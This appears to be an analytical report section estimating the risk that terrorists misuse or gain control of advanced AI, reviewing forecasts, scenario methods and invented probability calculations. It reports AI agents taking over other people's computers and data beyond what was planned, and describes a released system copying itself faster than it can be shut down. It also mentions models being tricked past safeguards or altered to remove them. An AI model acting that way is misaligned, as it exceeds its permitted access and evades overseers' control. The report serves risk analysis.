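In one of the UK's scenarios for 2030, open-source developers combine several AI systems into more capable agents that can plan, learn new skills and take over other people's data and computing power to finish a task. Most users try to avoid these side effects, but some set out to cause harm. Attacks on infrastructure become more frequent and severe, and intelligence services learn that terrorist groups are trying to develop biological weapons with these tools. The scenarios are not predictions, and they deliberately leave out new government action that might prevent the harm.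 About four years before 2030, however, OpenAI's agents took over other people's computers to finish a task.

Releasing a captured system to act on its own would require less of a terrorist than other uses, because he wouldn't need to understand its work, check its answers or keep it running for months. But the system would have to be far more capable. It would need to find its own computers and money, copy itself faster than people could shut the copies down, and keep going as defenders adapted. In 2023 the UK Government said that no AI system could yet do this. The agents at OpenAI got further than anyone had planned, but they still ran on OpenAI's machines, and the company could stop the tests once it understood what was happening. Any server that a copy escaped to would have an owner who could unplug it.

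Many experts consider a loss of control very unlikely. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* cites Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, among those who think such warnings are irresponsible because they draw attention away from present harms. That objection would hold even if the danger were real but small. The technical reasons to doubt the danger are getting weaker, because agents can now break into real companies and pass what they learn to each other. A released system would still face people with more computers and, in most cases, newer models. It would be most dangerous if it could do irreversible harm with a single attack in its first few days, because it would not need to survive for long.

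## Estimates of how likely it is

Nobody seems to have published a serious estimate of the probability that terrorists will take control of an AGI. The published estimates concern other events. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought it very unlikely that terrorists would destroy humanity, but gave no number. Banerjee and Aarne rated attempts to tamper with a model "moderately likely", and each of RAND's percentages covers a single step in a theft.

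### The first major AI-enabled attack

The most specific forecast is in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October. Casper and colleagues assume that a major attack has happened and work back to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have contributed to it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI may happen.

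In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. A cyberattack that hurt nobody could therefore count if it caused enough damage. The predictions cover only three kinds of attack, so they would exclude an AI-planned truck bomb that killed 100 people, even though it would pass the threshold. However, Brobst argued in Breaking Defense that terrorists were most likely to use AI for conventional attacks.

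Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He expects an attacker using a closed model to trick it with carefully worded requests. An attacker using an open-weight model could run it as published or alter a copy, which would cost at most a few thousand dollars. Both cases involve models that people can already access, without a theft, an infiltrator or a captured data centre, so his forecast is little help in estimating whether terrorists could take a model from its developer.

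According to Casper, a developer can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly, by combining refusals and monitoring with filtering dangerous research out of the training data. The best methods of training a model to refuse disguised requests usually take more than a million hours of chip time.

All four services in the GAO tests helped to plan attacks, which makes Casper's view look somewhat optimistic. But the tests did not cover biology, where developers have put their strictest filters. Either the four companies were not using every measure against other kinds of attack in spring 2026, or the measures work less well than Casper thinks.

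Casper gave no probability for a major attack. He told the Harvard Gazette that current trends suggest credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and that something will happen eventually because dangerous AI capabilities always spread. But the spread of a capability does not by itself make an attack inevitable, because it could spread widely without anyone who has it wanting to kill 50 people.

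He is most confident about cyberattacks. He thinks models as capable as Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may already be nearly strong enough for large attacks on infrastructure. Since open models trail closed ones by about six months, he said in October that an open model with the same hacking ability might appear by around Christmas. He is much less sure about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers publish less about them and no major AI-enabled attack of either kind has happened. He said the plotters of the New Delhi car bombing had also consulted models about poisons such as ricin, which is evidence that they were interested in chemical weapons but not that they had any success with them.

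These predictions are valuable because they are falsifiable, which makes them hard to reinterpret afterwards. But they describe how the first attack will happen, so nobody can score them until there has been one. Even then, people may disagree about whether AI made a difference, as they already do about Boko Haram.

### Ratings of catastrophic misuse

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a review published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers much larger disasters, namely existential catastrophes that people cause with transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society). It excludes cases in which an AI acts against its operators. Martin gives three of the main categories an overall rating.

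| Category | Severity | Plausibility | Part played by violent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | High | Moderate | Small: the scenarios mostly involve states |
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Moderate to high | Low | Radical groups, helped by authoritarian states, spread their ideology and take power |
| Decay of civilisation | Moderate to low | High | AI-made weapons spread and terrorist attacks become almost continuous |

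The main terrorism scenario, called "21st Century Visigoths", belongs to the last category, decay. In it, AI makes cyberattacks, drones and engineered diseases available to millions of people, and persuasive software helps terrorists recruit the technical experts they lack. Martin thinks most forms of decay have no clear path to existential catastrophe, but he treats this scenario as an exception. He says it may be comparable to war, the category he considers most dangerous.

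In that scenario, the danger comes from nearly everyone having the technology, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world, rather than from one group capturing a unique system. The scenario closest to terrorists ruling through AI is the one about radical groups, which Martin puts in the low-plausibility category, and even in that one several governments help the groups.

Martin says the scenario scores rest on intuition rather than rigorous analysis. The scores also assume a world ten to twenty years away in which AI has developed gradually and mostly does what its users want. A "high" plausibility rating for decay therefore doesn't mean that decay will probably happen. The rating also isn't specific to terrorism, because it covers everything from mass unemployment to addictive entertainment.

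Martin also draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among several scenarios. The answers therefore don't show how likely such a catastrophe is. Going by the medians, war, misuse and "other" scenarios received about 40% in total. "Other" received 20%, which leaves roughly 20% for war and misuse together. The misuse category also isn't limited to terrorists. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was two out of seven.

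*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) does isolate terrorism, but it estimates a change in the danger instead of its size. It asks what would happen to catastrophic terrorism if conflicts other than those between great powers became more common, and considers three quantities:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The paper concludes that more such conflict is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm, partly because AI would help groups plan and AI capabilities would spread through old and new channels. It has low confidence in a third effect, in which AI helps groups coordinate, and calls this only a "realistic possibility". Small increases would compound, so if all three quantities rose by 20%, the expected harm would rise by 73%. However, the paper's ratings don't give the starting level of expected harm, and if that level is very small, it would still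 be small after a 73% increase.

### Why past events mislead

The obvious way to estimate the danger is to count past cases, and there are no known cases of terrorists stealing a frontier model.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains that relying on that count runs into the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. It argues that advanced AI also poses a more basic difficulty than missing probabilities, because nobody can list everything that could go wrong. An analyst estimating the chance that a new drug will cause liver damage at least knows what liver damage is, whereas an analyst of advanced AI may have no defined outcome to assign a probability to.

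The record is also very short. If terrorists had a 50% chance each year of stealing a frontier model, there would still be about a 6% chance of four years without a theft. If the yearly chance were 10%, the chance of four years without a theft would be 66%. The absence of a known theft since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 therefore rules out only very high estimates.

American officials underestimated terrorists before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and overestimated them afterwards. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, describes how senior members of the Bush administration were so concerned with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaida. After the attacks, and the anthrax letters that killed five people weeks later, they became preoccupied with the idea of terrorists using weapons of mass destruction, and invaded Iraq partly for that reason. But in the following years terrorists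 produced only crude weapons of this kind, which killed few people, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*.

The same article argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists make pathogens that earlier militants could not. It considers these warnings more credible than earlier ones because they come from AI executives rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, because executives can also be wrong and some benefit when people believe their products are very powerful. The advances in the technology are a better reason to believe the warnings.

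Vivid scenarios can also distort estimates. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) notes that the failure to foresee aeroplanes as weapons has troubled policymakers ever since, and that many now use war games and even science fiction to think about AI. It calls the result "possibilistic" thinking, in which people ask what could happen instead of how likely it is. Such thinking gives a lot of weight to a captured AGI, because it is easy to picture and nobody can prove it impossible. Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* makes the sceptics' complaint about worst-case speculation, which applies especially strongly to this scenario.

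A vivid scenario can also distract from more likely ones. An article in TIME argues that a safety system built to detect only apocalyptic threats will miss earlier warning signs, because someone who asks about explosives today may be practising for a biological attack. That may be true of a few people, but most who ask about explosives will never attempt a biological attack. Explosives are dangerous enough to deserve attention anyway.

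Surveys have these problems too. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which people estimated the chance that terrorists would create autonomous weapons with advanced AI in the next decade or two. The question listed dams, nuclear power plants and sports arenas as possible targets, and people answered by moving a slider that started at zero. The examples may have raised their estimates and the starting point may have lowered them, though neither is evidence about the actual danger.

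### Scenarios that underwriters would price

Carpenter and colleagues want people to keep imagining scenarios but to put numbers on them. They borrow a method from American terrorism insurance, in which the government describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. One such exercise described a car bomb that spread radioactive material over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the time of day and the wind.

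They sort events into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Their process is meant to move events from the last group into the second before they happen:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge and price risks, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
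3. Meanwhile, they watch real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines all these figures into a new estimate of the overall risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

Leaving out ordinary gradual losses, their model comes down to a sum:

expected loss per year = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + … + λₙξₙ

Here λ is the expected number of events of a given kind per year, and ξ is the average loss from each. As an invented example, suppose the underwriters consider three scenarios. The first has a yearly chance of one in 100 and would kill 200 people, the second has a chance of one in 1,000 and would kill 10,000, and the third has a chance of one in 10,000 and would kill a million. The expected losses are two, ten and 100 deaths a year, or 112 in total, while an estimate based only on past events would be zero.

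The example also shows that the process can reduce alarm. If the underwriters examine the worst story and decide its chance is only one in a million, the total falls from 112 to 13. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed stories to restrain excessive pessimism because the details give people more to object to in an implausible story. A good story should include what would have prevented the disaster. They also want the underwriters to be independent of the writers, who may come to believe a story after spending months on it.

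This is better than relying on a count of zero, but it has weaknesses. Underwriters are good at pricing hurricane risk because there have been many hurricanes, but they have no comparable experience of stolen AI models. In the example, almost the whole total depended on one guess about a very rare event. If the scenarios overlap, the sum will include the same deaths twice. If the agency publishes every story, some may be useful to terrorists, so it would probably have to keep the most detailed ones secret. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process can't remove the deepest uncertainty, because there will always be events that nobody has imagined.

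### Multiplying the conditions

The five conditions for a decisive effect (motive, access, ability to run the system, time and effect) offer another way to estimate the likelihood, but such calculations deserve suspicion. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who say they have no special knowledge of AI, criticises seemingly precise estimates of the probability of catastrophe and recommends examining the pathways and assumptions instead. The calculation here uses only invented figures and is useful mainly for examining those pathways and assumptions.

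Take the event that, within ten years, at least one violent group steals a closed frontier model and achieves something decisive with it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group seriously tries, a 5% chance that it gets the weights if it tries, a 40% chance that it can then run the model, a 30% chance that it keeps the model long enough, and a 10% chance that the effect is decisive. Then:

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0003

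The combined estimate is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. If better hacking tools raise the chance of access from 5% to 20%, the estimate rises fourfold, to 0.12%. If motive becomes certain, the estimate only doubles. The estimate can rise most through the conditions that look hardest to meet, so a mistake about access or effect matters more than a mistake about motive.

But the calculation treats the conditions as independent. Better AI could help a group break in, install the model and do more with it afterwards. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI improves slowly over the ten years and a 20% chance that it improves quickly.

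| Condition (invented figures) | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Access | 2.5% | 15% | 5% |
| Ability to run it | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Time | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Effect | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| All five | 0.003% | 0.72% | 0.15% |

The average for each condition is unchanged, but the overall chance is now about 0.15%, five times as high as before. Nearly all of it comes from the future in which AI improves quickly, because the three difficult conditions become easier to meet together there.

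Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. With these figures, the chance of fast progress rises from 20% to 60% if a group has stolen the weights, which raises the chance that the group can run the model from 40% to 60%. People who estimate each condition separately tend to forget this adjustment, so their answer is too low.

Dependence can also lower the estimate. Defenders would have better AI too, which might help them find the group sooner. If fast progress cut the chance that the group has enough time from 30% to 5%, the overall figure would fall back to about 0.03%. A group might also lose interest in theft if it could soon download something just as good. Whether the estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on whether AI helps thieves more than the people looking for them, which nobody has measured.

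### Evidence and barriers at each level of control

The calculation covers only the theft of a closed model, and the other routes would need different figures. A single figure for "terrorists control AI" would mix events that have already happened with others that may never happen.

| Level of control | Routes | Main barrier | Strongest evidence | What would raise or lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
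| Use under safeguards | Ordinary or stolen accounts | Refusals, monitoring and bans | Juelich's interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members; the missile cell in Yemen | Raise: chat records showing that AI made an attack succeed. Lower: a repeat of the GAO tests in which persistent investigators fail |
| Use without safeguards | Bypassed safeguards, altered models run by others, hijacked agents | Developers' fixes, and the limited ability of models that others will host | Altered models failed every time in the tests that CBS News described, but there was little sign of terrorists using them | Raise: a reseller offering an altered model close to the frontier. Lower: effective checks by companies that rent out computing |
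| Possession of the weights | Downloads, theft, leaks, insiders | For open models, their ability and hardware needs; for closed ones, security as well | Anyone can download open weights; early Llama and Mistral models leaked; nobody has confirmed a break-in that took a closed frontier model's weights | Raise: a theft by a criminal gang, or an open model that matches Mythos 5 at hacking. Lower: outside proof that all leading developers have reached SL3 |
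| Command of the developer's running systems | Insiders, intruders | Shared approval of changes, monitoring, and the developer's power to cut access | xAI's account of employees changing Grok's instructions; OpenAI's slow discovery of what its own agents were doing | Raise: an extremist found in a post with access to a frontier model. Lower: rules that let nobody change a running model alone |
| Ability to train a better model | Building or seizing a large data centre, or lasting control of a developer | Tens of thousands of chips, with the power and staff to use them | The computing that frontier training takes; no violent group is known to have come close | Raise: an AI that finds large improvements with little computing. Lower: reliable tracking of large chip purchases |
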